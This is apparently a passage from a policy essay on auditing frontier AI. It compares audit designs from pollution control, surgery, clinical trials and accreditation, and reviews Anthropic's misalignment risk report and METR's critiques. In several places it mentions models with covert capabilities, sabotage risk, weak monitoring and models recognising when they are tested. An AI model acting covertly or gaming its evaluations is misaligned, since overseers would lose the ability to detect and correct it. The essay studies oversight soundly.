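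The experiment can't show how much assignment, central payment and re-checks each contributed, because the researchers introduced them together. When they added the accuracy bonus a year later, reported pollution at these plants rose by 0.26 standard deviations. That suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers didn't randomise it separately. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. An auditor could take the higher fee and still invent readings if nobody re-checked them, and could still win clients through a reputation for leniency if plants chose their own auditors. Anyone who copies only one part for AI evaluation has little reason to expect the full effect.

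The false reports may not have given the regulator false confidence, because its officials already considered the audits useless and barely reviewed them. They were right to distrust the audits, but the new system helped them tell clean plants from dirty ones, which distrust alone had not done.

Pollution is easier to re-check than AI safety, because a second team can repeat the measurement at the same chimney. For AI, a second team could repeat a random fifth of an auditor's tests, and someone could score the auditor on whether it finds planted faults. Duflo and colleagues' experiment also lasted only two years, and they warn that re-checkers might eventually collude with auditors.

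### Who evaluates, and with what access

| Evaluator | Who chooses and pays | Main strength | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Internal team | The developer | Can see almost everything and act before release | Its managers may want the product released |
| Hired auditor | The developer | Has outside expertise and a reputation to protect | Wants the next contract |
| Assigned auditor | A regulator or a shared fund | Gains nothing by pleasing the developer | Has to learn each company's systems, and few firms may be qualified |
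| Government tester | The state | Needs no fee from the developer | May depend on the developer's cooperation and has political superiors |

Central payment would remove only part of a developer's influence. An AI evaluator also needs access, and a developer that disliked the last report can grant less next time. A scheme that assigns auditors would therefore have to guarantee access as well as the fee. Assignments should probably last longer than a year, as Duflo and colleagues suggest for fields where auditors need time to learn a client's business.

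*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors disclose financial relationships, that standard contract terms stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and that people wait before moving between AI companies and audit firms. It does not go as far as recommending that auditors be assigned to companies, but it calls for urgent work on other ways to pay them. Several of its contributors work for organisations that evaluate or certify AI systems and could benefit from more demand for audits.

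An auditor who sees only a model's outputs can show what the model can do, but will have trouble showing what it can't. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 through an API on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, which weren't enough to establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still judged the model probably unable to fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks. It based this judgment partly on past trends and a small amount of extra information from Anthropic.

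Internal records can reveal faults that no test of the public product would find. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one such fault. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that stop Anthropic's models from helping to build biological weapons did not run on its human feedback platforms, where about 50,000 people had around 133 million exchanges with the models. A tester with an ordinary customer account would presumably have found the filters working. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its own risk report, which counts in favour of internal teams, although the gap had lasted eleven months.

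An auditor who finds a problem must also be free to publish it. If auditors write six favourable reports and four unfavourable ones, and developers block three of the unfavourable ones, readers will see seven reports, 86% of them favourable, though each may be honest. A public register that lists every audit before it begins would show that three reports were missing.

A developer's right to redact a report does less damage if the auditor can say how much the redactions matter. METR did this for four companies in its *Frontier Risk Report*, stating that, apart from exceptions it noted, none of the redacted information was important to its conclusions. METR had much deeper access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other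 developers move faster. METR was free to say so, and listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. But it said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so outsiders cannot check the judgements that mattered most.

Reviewers can help readers judge a report when some of its evidence is not public. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied both redacted and unredacted drafts, which allows a reviewer to check whether the public version still supports the conclusion. METR's later review of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) listed public and non-public evidence separately, so readers can at least see how much they have to take on trust.

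### Four levels of assurance

The four levels of assurance in *Frontier AI Auditing* differ mainly in how far the auditor has to believe what the company says.

| Level | How the auditor works | What the auditor can conclude | What could still be wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Tests a system for a few weeks, mainly through its programming interface | This system has certain properties, if the company's account of it is accurate | Much of what the company said about itself |
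| 2 | Sees more non-public information and examines the whole company | The company manages its main risks roughly as it says | Statements the auditor had no means of checking |
| 3 | Takes few assumptions for granted across the company's systems and processes | The company's safety claims hold, with little reliance on its word | The company may have deceived the auditor on something important |
| 4 | Verifies continuously and looks for active deception | The claims hold, and the company is not hiding anything that would materially change the verdict | Dangers that nobody has thought to look for |

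The proposal describes level 1 as the best of current practice and recommends it as a baseline for all frontier AI, meaning systems no more than a year behind the most capable. It sets level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies and treats levels 3 and 4 as not yet feasible. If that is right, no auditor can currently rule out that a leading developer has deceived them about something important.

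The levels do not measure how good the tests are. An auditor could reach level 4, establish that the company had been completely honest, and still miss most faults because both relied on an insensitive test. A report should therefore give the auditor's sensitivity along with the level. Under the proposal, findings would also lapse automatically when their key assumptions stop holding, for example after a major change to the model.

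### Accepting a conclusion but not the argument

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, as "low". According to The Next Web, the company had called this risk "very low" in February. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) sets out its argument as a series of claims. These include that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (roughly, the ability to do harm without anyone noticing), and that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in general is very unlikely to exist without the company's knowledge. If such misalignment did exist, the report claims, safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The report includes a review of the assessment by Claude, one of the models it covers.

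METR published its own review in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk.

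Someone can accept a conclusion and reject much of the argument for it without contradiction. The following invented figures show how a company and a reviewer could agree about today's model but disagree greatly about the next one.

| | Company | Reviewer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that the model could cause a catastrophe unnoticed | 10% | 1% |
| Chance that it would try, if it could | 5% | 30% |
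| Chance that safeguards would fail, if it tried | 40% | 80% |
| Overall risk | 0.2% | 0.24% |
| Overall risk if the next model has a 50% chance of being capable enough | 1% | 12% |

The reviewer's agreement with the company about the current model's overall risk depends almost entirely on the model being too weak, and it should expire when that changes. A board member who reads only the overall risk would wrongly think that the reviewer had confirmed the company's argument. Reviewers should state which claim their verdict depends on and what evidence would make them withdraw it.

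Doubt about the methods also limits how much the risk report should reassure anyone. Suppose Anthropic's methods would give a verdict of "low" 95% of the time if the risk were low and 70% of the time if it were high. Someone who thought there was a 20% chance that the risk was high should lower that only to about 16% after a "low" verdict.

The redactions, whatever their purpose, may also have left readers of the public report more confident than the reviewers. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

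Jurkovic and colleagues called their review relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to the company's comments. That is a good sign, but one published review cannot show what Anthropic would do with a more damaging one.

METR had more access when it reviewed another section of the same report, on the risks of AI automating research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risks had been low, but thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The two reviews covered different subjects, so they don't show that better access caused the sharper disagreement. But METR agreed in October mainly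 because capabilities were limited, so any sign that capabilities are passing a threshold is a reason to revisit that conclusion.

Anthropic has since expanded METR's access. According to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), the company announced on 15 October that six METR staff would be able to use internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk assessment team. It also gave up any veto over publication of their risk analysis.

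In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) doubts that METR can act as a check on Anthropic, because METR has too few staff and is not meaningfully independent, and because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that accountants with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

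The October review was more critical than one would expect from a captured evaluator, though it supported Anthropic's main conclusion. Changing who pays would not remove friendships. The auditors in Gujarat became more truthful despite their ties to clients, but they knew that someone might repeat their readings. A reasonable test of METR's judgement would be to have a team without such ties examine some of the same evidence, provided Anthropic gave that team the same access.

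### What the White House accord and state laws require

The six companies that signed the White House accord must hire their auditors by 31 December 2026, a month before the minimum standards for their internal controls are due, so they may choose the auditors before those standards exist. Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that companies face no penalty for missing a deadline. The White House says the auditors will "monitor model safety" (quoted by Stan), which could mean anything from reading monthly summaries to testing every model before release.

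Gujarat's old audit system was stricter on paper. It also let the audited party choose and pay the auditor, but the regulator could disqualify dishonest auditors and close plants that failed to submit a report. The AI companies do have more valuable reputations than a textile plant, and their auditors may too. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation can improve audits in a market with only a few large auditors, but they think recent American history shows that reputation is not enough without oversight.

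State law mostly requires disclosure from developers of the most capable models. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report the extent to which outside evaluators helped assess a new model, but it doesn't require them to hire an auditor. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, also focuses on published safety plans and incident reports. New York City's rules on hiring tools do require an independent audit, but employers decide whether the rules apply to them.

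Federal law could override some of these rules. A leaked bill that Anthropic had drafted and shared with Congress would have displaced significant parts of state law (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, 2026). The Next Web reported that evaluators would need no licence under the draft, and that Anthropic had promised to rewrite the wording on state law (*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, October 2026).

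### Who should set the auditors' standard

The accord does not define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. This is Desai's main complaint in *Schellman CEO* (2026), which calls for minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships and independent review of auditors' work. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, and would gain if companies had to buy from accredited firms. The complaint is still fair because, as Desai points out, two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality, and one of them could hire the firm that helped design the controls under review.

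*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of American public companies. The non-profit would set standards, subject to government approval, and could revoke an auditor's accreditation. No single developer or audit firm would control the standards, though experienced auditors would probably still have considerable influence over them.

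Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects that it is too early to talk about auditing the risk of losing control of AI. Companies do not yet make structured claims about this risk that an auditor could clearly verify or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure it. The objection is strong for broad claims like "the risk of catastrophe is low" but much weaker for narrower ones. An auditor could check today whether safety filters run on every platform, or whether a company reviews the alerts from its monitoring system. Audits could start with claims like these while researchers work on the harder ones.

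Accreditation alone would not be enough. Gujarat's auditors had to meet technical standards and renew their certification every two years, but many still reported false readings. An oversight body would add more by repeating a sample of each auditor's work than by only checking qualifications and paperwork. It should also publish how often its results differed from the auditors'.

### Liability for false assurance

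An auditor who gives false assurance may face a lawsuit, but often not from the people who relied on the report. In the American case Ultramares v. Touche (1931), a lender sued accountants who had certified the balance sheet of a company that turned out to be insolvent. New York's highest court ruled that the lender could sue for fraud but not for ordinary negligence, since accountants might otherwise owe unlimited sums to people they had never dealt with. Many American states have since allowed claims by lenders and investors whom the auditor knew would rely on its work, but a pharmacy customer harmed by a certified AI assistant would usually have a weaker connection to the auditor than any lender.

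A narrow scope can protect an auditor too. The French company PIP made breast implants from industrial silicone while the certifier TÜV Rheinland was auditing its quality system. In 2017 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that such a certifier has no general duty to examine the devices or make surprise visits, although it must act on evidence that a device may not meet the requirements. An AI auditor who agreed only to review documents could probably make a similar defence, so buyers have another reason to read the scope.

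Regulators can sometimes act when customers cannot. In 2014 TRUSTe, which sold privacy seals, agreed to pay $200,000 to settle US Federal Trade Commission charges that it had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual reviews it had promised. The settlement came to less than $200 per skipped review, which might well be less than a careful review would have cost.

A penalty deters careless auditing only if

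chance of getting caught × penalty > money saved by cutting corners.

Suppose an auditor can save $500,000 by skipping the hardest tests. If the chance of getting caught is 2%, the penalty has to exceed $25 million to deter them, which might bankrupt a small firm. If an oversight body re-checks a random 20% of audits and always detects the missing tests, a penalty above $2.5 million is enough. A low chance of getting caught may also be why the threat of losing their licence did so little to deter auditors in Gujarat, since hardly anyone was checking their readings before the experiment.

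Too much liability might lead auditors to refuse the riskiest systems, which most need scrutiny, or to fill their reports with so many disclaimers that nobody could use them. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends legal protection for auditors who act in good faith, provided they follow established best practice. But an auditor could follow a checklist, miss an obvious fault and still be protected. A better condition would also require auditors to keep their raw results for re-checking and to publish the share of planted faults they found.

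## What other fields found when they codified their checks

Gujarat changed its pollution audits as part of an experiment designed to measure the effect. Most fields codified their checks first and studied the results later, usually with weaker designs. Some of these studies found a large benefit and others found none, even for the same checklist.

### Surgical checklists

The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist has 19 items, which the surgical team confirms aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. Among other things, team members introduce themselves, check that they have the right patient and the right part of the body, and confirm that the patient has had any necessary antibiotics within the past hour.

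*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared patients before and after eight hospitals in eight countries introduced a checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) made the same comparison across the province, where the government had told hospitals to report publicly how often they used a checklist. Haugen (2015) reported a trial in Norway in which five surgical specialties adopted the checklist one after another, in random order. The trial covered 5,295 operations at two hospitals, according to Physician's Weekly.

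| | Eight hospitals | Ontario | Norway |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comparison | Before and after | Before and after | Random order of adoption |
| Operations | 7,688 | 215,711 | 5,295 |
| Deaths | 1.5%, then 0.8% | 0.71%, then 0.65% | No significant change |
| Complications | 11.0%, then 7.0% | 3.86%, then 3.82% | 19.9% without the list, 11.5% with it |

The eight-hospital study had no comparison group, so its estimate of the checklist's effect includes the effect of anything else that improved at the same time. Haynes and colleagues kept the study under a year to limit this problem. Besides providing the checklist, the researchers told each hospital where its care had fallen short, then helped to train staff and visited in person.

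Results for individual hospitals suggest that the list's effects differed between them. More than a third of the overall drop in complications came from one hospital with 9% of the patients. Before the study, it had none of the safety policies the researchers asked about. The share of its patients who received antibiotics correctly rose from 30% to 96%, and wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. The overall result remained significant without this hospital, but it is the clearest example of how a list can prompt staff to do something useful that they had often skipped.

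The result at another hospital, in a high-income country, is harder to explain. For 94% of patients, its teams already performed all six safety steps that the researchers measured, and that figure did not change. Complications still fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. The team briefings, whose quality the researchers could not measure, may have helped, or the cause may have had little to do with the list.

### Why the checklist studies disagree

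Ontario had enough data to detect a halving of deaths but did not find one. The 95% interval for the change in the odds of death runs from a 20% reduction to a 3% increase. However, the study could easily have missed a smaller benefit. A study needs about 209,000 operations in each period, roughly twice as many as Ontario had, for an 80% chance of detecting a 10% reduction from a death rate of 0.71%. If the measured fall of 0.06 percentage points was real, it amounted to about 64 fewer deaths in three months, which would easily justify the effort of reading out a checklist.

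The two studies also disagree less about deaths than their headline results suggest. At the four hospitals in high-income countries that Haynes and colleagues studied, one of them in Toronto, deaths fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could have been chance. The studies disagree more about complications, which fell significantly at these four hospitals, from 10.3% to 7.1%. Some of that disagreement may be due to measurement, because trained staff followed patients through their charts in the Haynes study, while Urbach and colleagues relied on administrative records, which can miss complications.

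The weaker designs may have exaggerated the benefit, because people often perform better when they know they are being studied (the Hawthorne effect). Haynes and colleagues found that having an observer in the operating room did not explain the fall in complications, but the teams without an observer were also in the study.

The Norwegian trial handles general trends better, because specialties still waiting for the checklist served as a comparison. But five specialties can adopt a checklist in only 120 orders, so the random order alone cannot produce a p-value below 1/120, or about 0.008. The published value, below 0.001, also depends on statistical assumptions about individual patients. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 checklist studies, reports that the trial's groups were unbalanced and that the analysis left out about a quarter of the checklist-period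 operations because staff had not complied. Including those operations would probably have made the benefit smaller, but cancelling it would have required an implausible complication rate of about 45% among them.

Another explanation is that many Ontario teams ticked the boxes without having the conversations. Haugen (2019) regards the quality of implementation as decisive. After June 2010, Ontario's hospitals used the checklist in at least 98% of operations by their own account. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* describes an editorial in which the patient safety researcher Lucian Leape doubted these figures. The province did not require formal team training, though 97 of the 101 hospitals had some special programme to introduce the checklist.

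Urbach and colleagues cite evidence from a Dutch hospital whose staff fully completed the checklist in only 39% of operations. Compared with the period before the checklist, the odds of death were 77% lower when teams completed it, but 57% higher when they did not. An unused checklist cannot have caused the extra deaths, so teams probably skipped it more often when patients were very ill or time was short. The same selection makes the 77% reduction overstate the checklist's benefit.

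Researchers still disagree about the evidence. In Urbach, Dimick and colleagues' *Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?*, Haynes and the surgeon Atul Gawande argue that the checklist saves lives, while Urbach and Dimick say the evidence is too weak to be sure. PSNet, a US government site on patient safety, mentions the concern that checklists may do little where care is already good, which fits the results reasonably well. A checklist probably helps most where staff often omit basic steps and then take the list seriously. The Ontario results make it very unlikely that simply requiring a checklist halves deaths, but a modest benefit is still possible. The province's 98% figure measured whether hospitals said they had used the list, so it was a poor guide to how seriously staff took it or whether it helped.

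### Registering the outcome before the result

Urbach and colleagues also tested 17 specific complications. Unplanned returns to the operating room became significantly rarer, while two other complications became significantly more common. Researchers free to choose their main outcome after seeing these results could have reported that checklists prevent repeat operations.

Trial registration is meant to prevent this. Researchers enter the trial in a public register and declare which outcome will decide whether the treatment worked. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, none had been registered before publication, and 17 (57%) found a significant benefit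 on the main outcome. All 25 trials published from 2000 onwards had been registered, and 2 (8%) found a benefit.

Choosing which outcome to report as the main one could explain a difference this large. Of the 25 later trials, 12 found a significant benefit on some other heart-related outcome. If their researchers had been able to report that outcome as the main one, between 48% and 56% of the later trials would have looked successful, depending on whether the 12 include the 2 that really succeeded. A drug that does nothing has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant benefit on a single outcome, but a 22% chance of showing one on at least one of ten independent outcomes.

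The comparison still cannot prove that registration caused the fall. Every trial in the later period was registered and none in the earlier one was, so anything else that changed around 2000 could have caused it. Kaplan and Irvin looked for other causes. The share of trials that used a placebo had hardly changed, and industry involvement should have pushed results the other way. But ordinary heart care had improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to add anything, and the institute had become more involved in running the trials.

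Two details in the published tables also weaken the case that the register caused the drop in successes. First, 18 of the 25 later trials had received their first funding before 2000, the year the register opened, so their researchers must have registered them partway through. The register could still stop them from changing the main outcome later, but it could not have fixed the outcome at the start. Second, among trials whose main outcome was death from any cause, which is hard to redefine after the fact, successes fell from three of five in the earlier period to none of four in the later one. These numbers are too small to prove anything, but they suggest that more than reporting had changed.

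With a Registered Report, a journal reviews the plan for a study and decides whether to publish it before anyone knows the results, so neither the researchers nor the journal can hold back a disappointing answer. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers. A paper's first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the Registered Reports.

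The 96% is suspicious even without the comparison. A study's statistical power is its chance of detecting an effect that exists. If a share *t* of hypotheses are true and false ones pass 5% of the time, the share of positive results should be

*t* × power + (1 − *t*) × 5%.

Even if every hypothesis were true, the average study would need 96% power for 96% of results to be positive, far above the 80% that researchers commonly aim for. With 80% power, a positive rate of 44% would mean that about half the hypotheses were true, which is much easier to believe. Researchers, journals or both are therefore almost certainly selecting which results appear in ordinary papers.

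It is less certain how much of the 52-point gap is due to the new format, because researchers choose whether to use it. They may prefer it for risky ideas or for repeating findings they already doubt, and either would produce fewer positive results under any rules. Scheel and colleagues say only that less publication bias and fewer false positives plausibly explain part of the gap. O'Mahony's (2023) thesis, *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, compared Registered Reports with closely matched ordinary papers. Matching makes such comparisons fairer, but it cannot remove unrecorded differences.

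These two cases come closer to false confidence than the surgical studies do, because they concern how often researchers report positive results. A doctor who read in 1995 that a drug had succeeded on its main outcome may not have known that the researchers could have chosen that outcome after seeing the results. But neither study measured what readers believed or how many of the reported effects were real. If experienced readers already discounted positive results heavily, the rules may have reduced false confidence by much less than they reduced positive findings. The rules could also have made some readers too sceptical of treatments that work.

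### Hospital accreditation

American hospitals can apply for accreditation from a private body, usually the Joint Commission, which inspects them against written standards. Otherwise, a state agency inspects them. *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 that the states had inspected. The data covered more than 4.2 million Medicare patients over 65 (Crist, Reuters Health). Death rates did not differ significantly, and accredited hospitals readmitted slightly fewer patients. Lam and colleagues also found no evidence that patients benefit more from Joint Commission accreditation than from accreditation by its competitors.

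The main weakness is the comparison group. State inspectors had checked the other hospitals too, so the study shows that death rates were about the same under two kinds of inspection, but not what would happen without inspection. Hospitals also choose whether to seek accreditation, so the two groups may differ in ways the researchers could not adjust for.

Pellegrini (2019) objects that accreditation cannot improve everything and that studies should measure the outcomes it is designed to improve. This is reasonable if the accreditor names those outcomes beforehand. Otherwise, defenders of accreditation can pick whichever outcome improved, as the heart researchers could before registration. Patients also probably see accreditation as a sign of good care in general, so a finding about deaths matters to them whatever the standards were meant to achieve.

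Pellegrini cites a count in which only 2% of accreditation studies were negative. A later review, *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, found 24 studies of patient outcomes, of which 15 reported a benefit and 5 reported none. The studies that found lower death rates covered only two accreditation schemes, one American and one Danish. Some compared hospitals that met more of the standards with hospitals that met fewer, but well-run hospitals probably have both better paperwork and fewer deaths. The South Korean study *Association between Accreditation and In-Hospital Mortality in Patients with Major Cardiovascular Diseases* avoids that problem by following the same hospitals over time. It found fewer deaths from heart attacks and strokes after accreditation, but treatment for both may have been improving anyway.

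Inspections may also improve care only while they last. *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys at US hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) found slightly lower death rates among patients admitted during inspection weeks than among those admitted in the weeks before and after. If staff are more careful during inspections, inspectors see better care than most patients get.

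### Structured methods for intelligence analysts

After the September 11 attacks and the mistaken assessments of Iraq's weapons, the United States required its intelligence agencies to use structured analytic techniques, which are written methods for reasoning about evidence. One of the best known is the analysis of competing hypotheses. The analyst lists every hypothesis, rates how well each piece of evidence fits each one, sets aside evidence that fits them all equally well, and favours the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. The method is meant to counter confirmation bias, which can make people too sure of a wrong answer.

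In *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 British intelligence analysts to learn and use the technique or to work however they liked. The analysts had to decide which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They had each tribe's share of the population, 12 facts about the man, such as the languages he spoke, and how common each trait was in each tribe. By a standard probability calculation, the most likely tribe was the Conda, at 46%.

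| | Used the technique | Untrained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chose the likeliest tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Checked whether changed assumptions would alter the answer | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Reached the conclusion that their own working supported | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |

Random guessing would have been correct a quarter of the time, so neither group did well. The technique led more people to test their assumptions and brought their ratings of how useful each fact was much closer to the correct values, but it did not increase the number of correct answers.

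The analysts also gave a probability for each of the four tribes. These should have added up to 100%, but the total averaged 177% in the group using the technique and 154% in the other. The difference between the groups could be due to chance. But anyone whose probabilities total 177% must be too confident about at least one tribe, so the technique did not eliminate false confidence.

One reason may be that only 5 of the 25 analysts followed the technique's central rule, which is to count just the evidence against each hypothesis. Most of the others weighed the evidence on both sides. Following the rule might not have helped, however, because the rule ignores how likely each hypothesis was to begin with and how strongly the remaining evidence supports it. For example, if nine facts strongly support one hypothesis and a tenth counts heavily against it, while a rival has no support and one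 mild objection, the technique ranks the rival first.

The experiment was so small that the trained group's success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 24 points lower to 29 points higher than the other group's, so a real benefit is possible. The task was also artificially tidy, although Dhami and colleagues see no reason why the technique should do better on messier problems. They also describe an earlier study of 24 people in which the technique reduced confirmation bias only in those without experience as analysts. Karvetski and Mandel (2023), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, tested the technique on evidence of doubtful reliability and found that it did not make people's probabilities more consistent.

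### What separated the successes from the failures

| Case | What the rule fixed in advance | Could outsiders see a breach? | Was the use real? | Did users learn about outcomes? | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Checklist, eight hospitals | Checks at three points | Partly, through data collectors | Yes, but incomplete | They learned of shortcomings before starting | Large fall in complications |
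| Checklist, Ontario | Similar checks | Hardly, since hospitals reported on themselves | Unknown | Required reports covered use only | No significant fall |
| Trial registration | The main outcome | Yes, by comparing the register with the paper | Yes | Not part of the rule | Far fewer positive results |
| Registered Reports | The plan and the decision to publish | Yes, at least to reviewers | Yes | Not part of the rule | Far fewer positive results |
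| Hospital accreditation | Many general standards | Partly, during inspections | Varied | Unclear | No significant difference in deaths |
| Competing hypotheses | How to weigh evidence | Only by studying the analyst's notes | Mostly not | Not during the task | No gain in accuracy |

The largest changes came where a rule removed a choice that people would otherwise have made after seeing the results, and where an outsider could catch them breaking it. Gujarat's reformed audits met the second condition, because auditors knew that someone might repeat their readings. The weakest results came where users could claim to have followed the method and nobody checked. Feedback may also matter, but the main evidence for it here is the eight-hospital study, which combined feedback with training and visits.

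This inference rests on six cases, which are too few to separate four features that tend to occur together, and anyone who draws up such a table already knows how each case turned out. The researchers also measured success in different ways. Registration looks very effective partly because it directly controls what Kaplan and Irvin counted, which is whether a trial reports success on its main outcome. Accreditation has to affect thousands of daily decisions before it can change a death rate. Judged by how many heart patients survived, registration might look no better than accreditation.

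Breaches of procedure should be easier to detect in AI evaluation than in surgery. Nobody can replay an operation to see whether the team paused, but software can record every prompt, response and setting in a test. An outside reviewer could then check a sample of the records instead of trusting a compliance figure like Ontario's 98%.

Fixing decisions in advance will be harder. A heart trial takes years and needs many patients, so researchers can hardly run one in secret and register it afterwards. An AI developer can run a benchmark in an afternoon, see the score, and then register a plan that is certain to succeed. Registering an AI test therefore means little unless the developer could not have run it beforehand, for example because an outside evaluator holds the questions.

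Feedback is also slower and less reliable in AI evaluation than in surgery. A surgeon usually knows within a month whether the patient survived, while a fault that an AI evaluator missed may take a year to cause harm, or may cause harm that no one traces to the model. Evaluators who want to know how often they are wrong will need to test themselves on planted faults. A model may also recognise that it is being tested.

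## Measuring whether a procedure reduces false confidence in AI

Aviation software has an excellent safety record, and its developers follow written standards, but researchers know little about how much the standards contribute to that record. Graydon and Holloway, two NASA researchers who ran a workshop on this question in 2014, point out that careful developers might produce safe software with or without a standard. They consider relying on a standard without knowing whether it works to be an experiment, one that will probably not produce a definite answer unless someone plans what data to collect. Companies and governments that adopt evaluation procedures for AI are running the same kind of experiment, but without aviation's decades of safe operation.

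### What it means for a procedure to work

Few standards include a testable statement of what they should achieve. ISO 26262, a standard for car electronics, offers guidance to "help avoid" certain risks, a claim that hardly any accident record could disprove. Graydon and Holloway therefore list several things people might mean by saying that a standard works. The table applies these to a procedure for testing the pharmacy assistant.

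| Meaning of "works" | Example | What a study would measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It limits how uncertain a claim is | Fewer assistants pass while giving dangerous doses in more than 1% of conversations | False passes, and how well people's confidence matches the facts |
| It prevents or catches particular mistakes | Evaluators notice that an AI grader misses dangerous answers | How often evaluators make those mistakes |
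| It makes people more competent | Evaluators learn to look for leaked questions, or unqualified firms leave the market | Evaluators' skill, even without the document in front of them |
| It gives officials leverage | A regulator withholds approval until the developer fixes a fault | Systems that developers change or withdraw after an objection |

Limiting uncertainty is the meaning closest to reducing false confidence, but a procedure could fail at that and still be useful. Even a vague procedure might let a competent regulator block a dangerous system. A trial would miss this benefit if its assessors had no power to refuse approval. Some people at the workshop thought that the best teams would keep building safe software without their standards. If the same is true of AI evaluators, a trial that recruits only experts will understate how much a procedure helps non-experts.

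Researchers must also decide whether to study the procedure's text, the way people apply it, or one particular way of following it. Studying the text takes the least work, because one person can read it and look for gaps, such as the lack of a minimum sample size in the international network's rule on AI graders. But evaluators may interpret the text differently or ignore parts of it. Studying real evaluations shows those differences, but companies may refuse to release the records.

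Graydon and Holloway call a particular way of following a standard a "recipe". For the pharmacy chain, a recipe might be 299 unrelated questions, two pharmacists who score the answers separately, and a trial run with an agent that does nothing. A study of that recipe is useful to anyone who uses it, whichever standard they follow. But evaluators may work more carefully when an outside auditor will check them, so a good result under outside audit may not hold for a company that checks itself.

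The most direct way to assess a procedure is to compare outcomes at companies that use it and companies that don't, but harmful incidents may be too rare to compare, and the companies may differ in other ways. Testing one step at a time is easier. For example, researchers could randomly choose which evaluators must check the AI grader's scores against a pharmacist's. But the value of a step can depend on the other steps, since an accurate grader adds little if all 299 questions are about paracetamol.

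Researchers can also test a condition that any working procedure has to meet, such as giving similar results when competent people make different but reasonable choices. Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, ran such a test on AI for public services. Eight setups of OpenAI's GPT-4o sorted 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into 21 topics. Their accuracy, measured against labels from human coders, was between 68.2% and 70.3%, but 24.3% of the questions received different labels from different setups. An official who saw only one accuracy figure would not know this. For another 191 questions, all eight setups gave the same label but the human coders had chosen a different one, so agreement between setups doesn't prove a label right either. Such tests can therefore expose a bad procedure but can't show that a procedure works.

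Another option is to check whether a procedure solves known problems, as Zhu and colleagues did when they used their checklist to correct CVE-Bench. This is a sensible minimum, but new systems may fail in new ways, and new rules can cause problems of their own.

For standards that have levels, *Nothing is Certain but Doubt and Tests* (McDermid, 2014) proposes another test, which is to check whether higher levels reduce uncertainty more than lower ones. This test would suit the four levels of assurance in *Frontier AI Auditing*. If auditors' conclusions at level 2 were wrong as often as those at level 1, companies would have little reason to pay for level 2. McDermid suggests starting with an expert review of the standard's text, then running an experiment, perhaps with students, and only then using company data. Each stage is harder than the last, and the expert review would indicate whether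 the others are worth doing.

### Scoring what decision-makers believe

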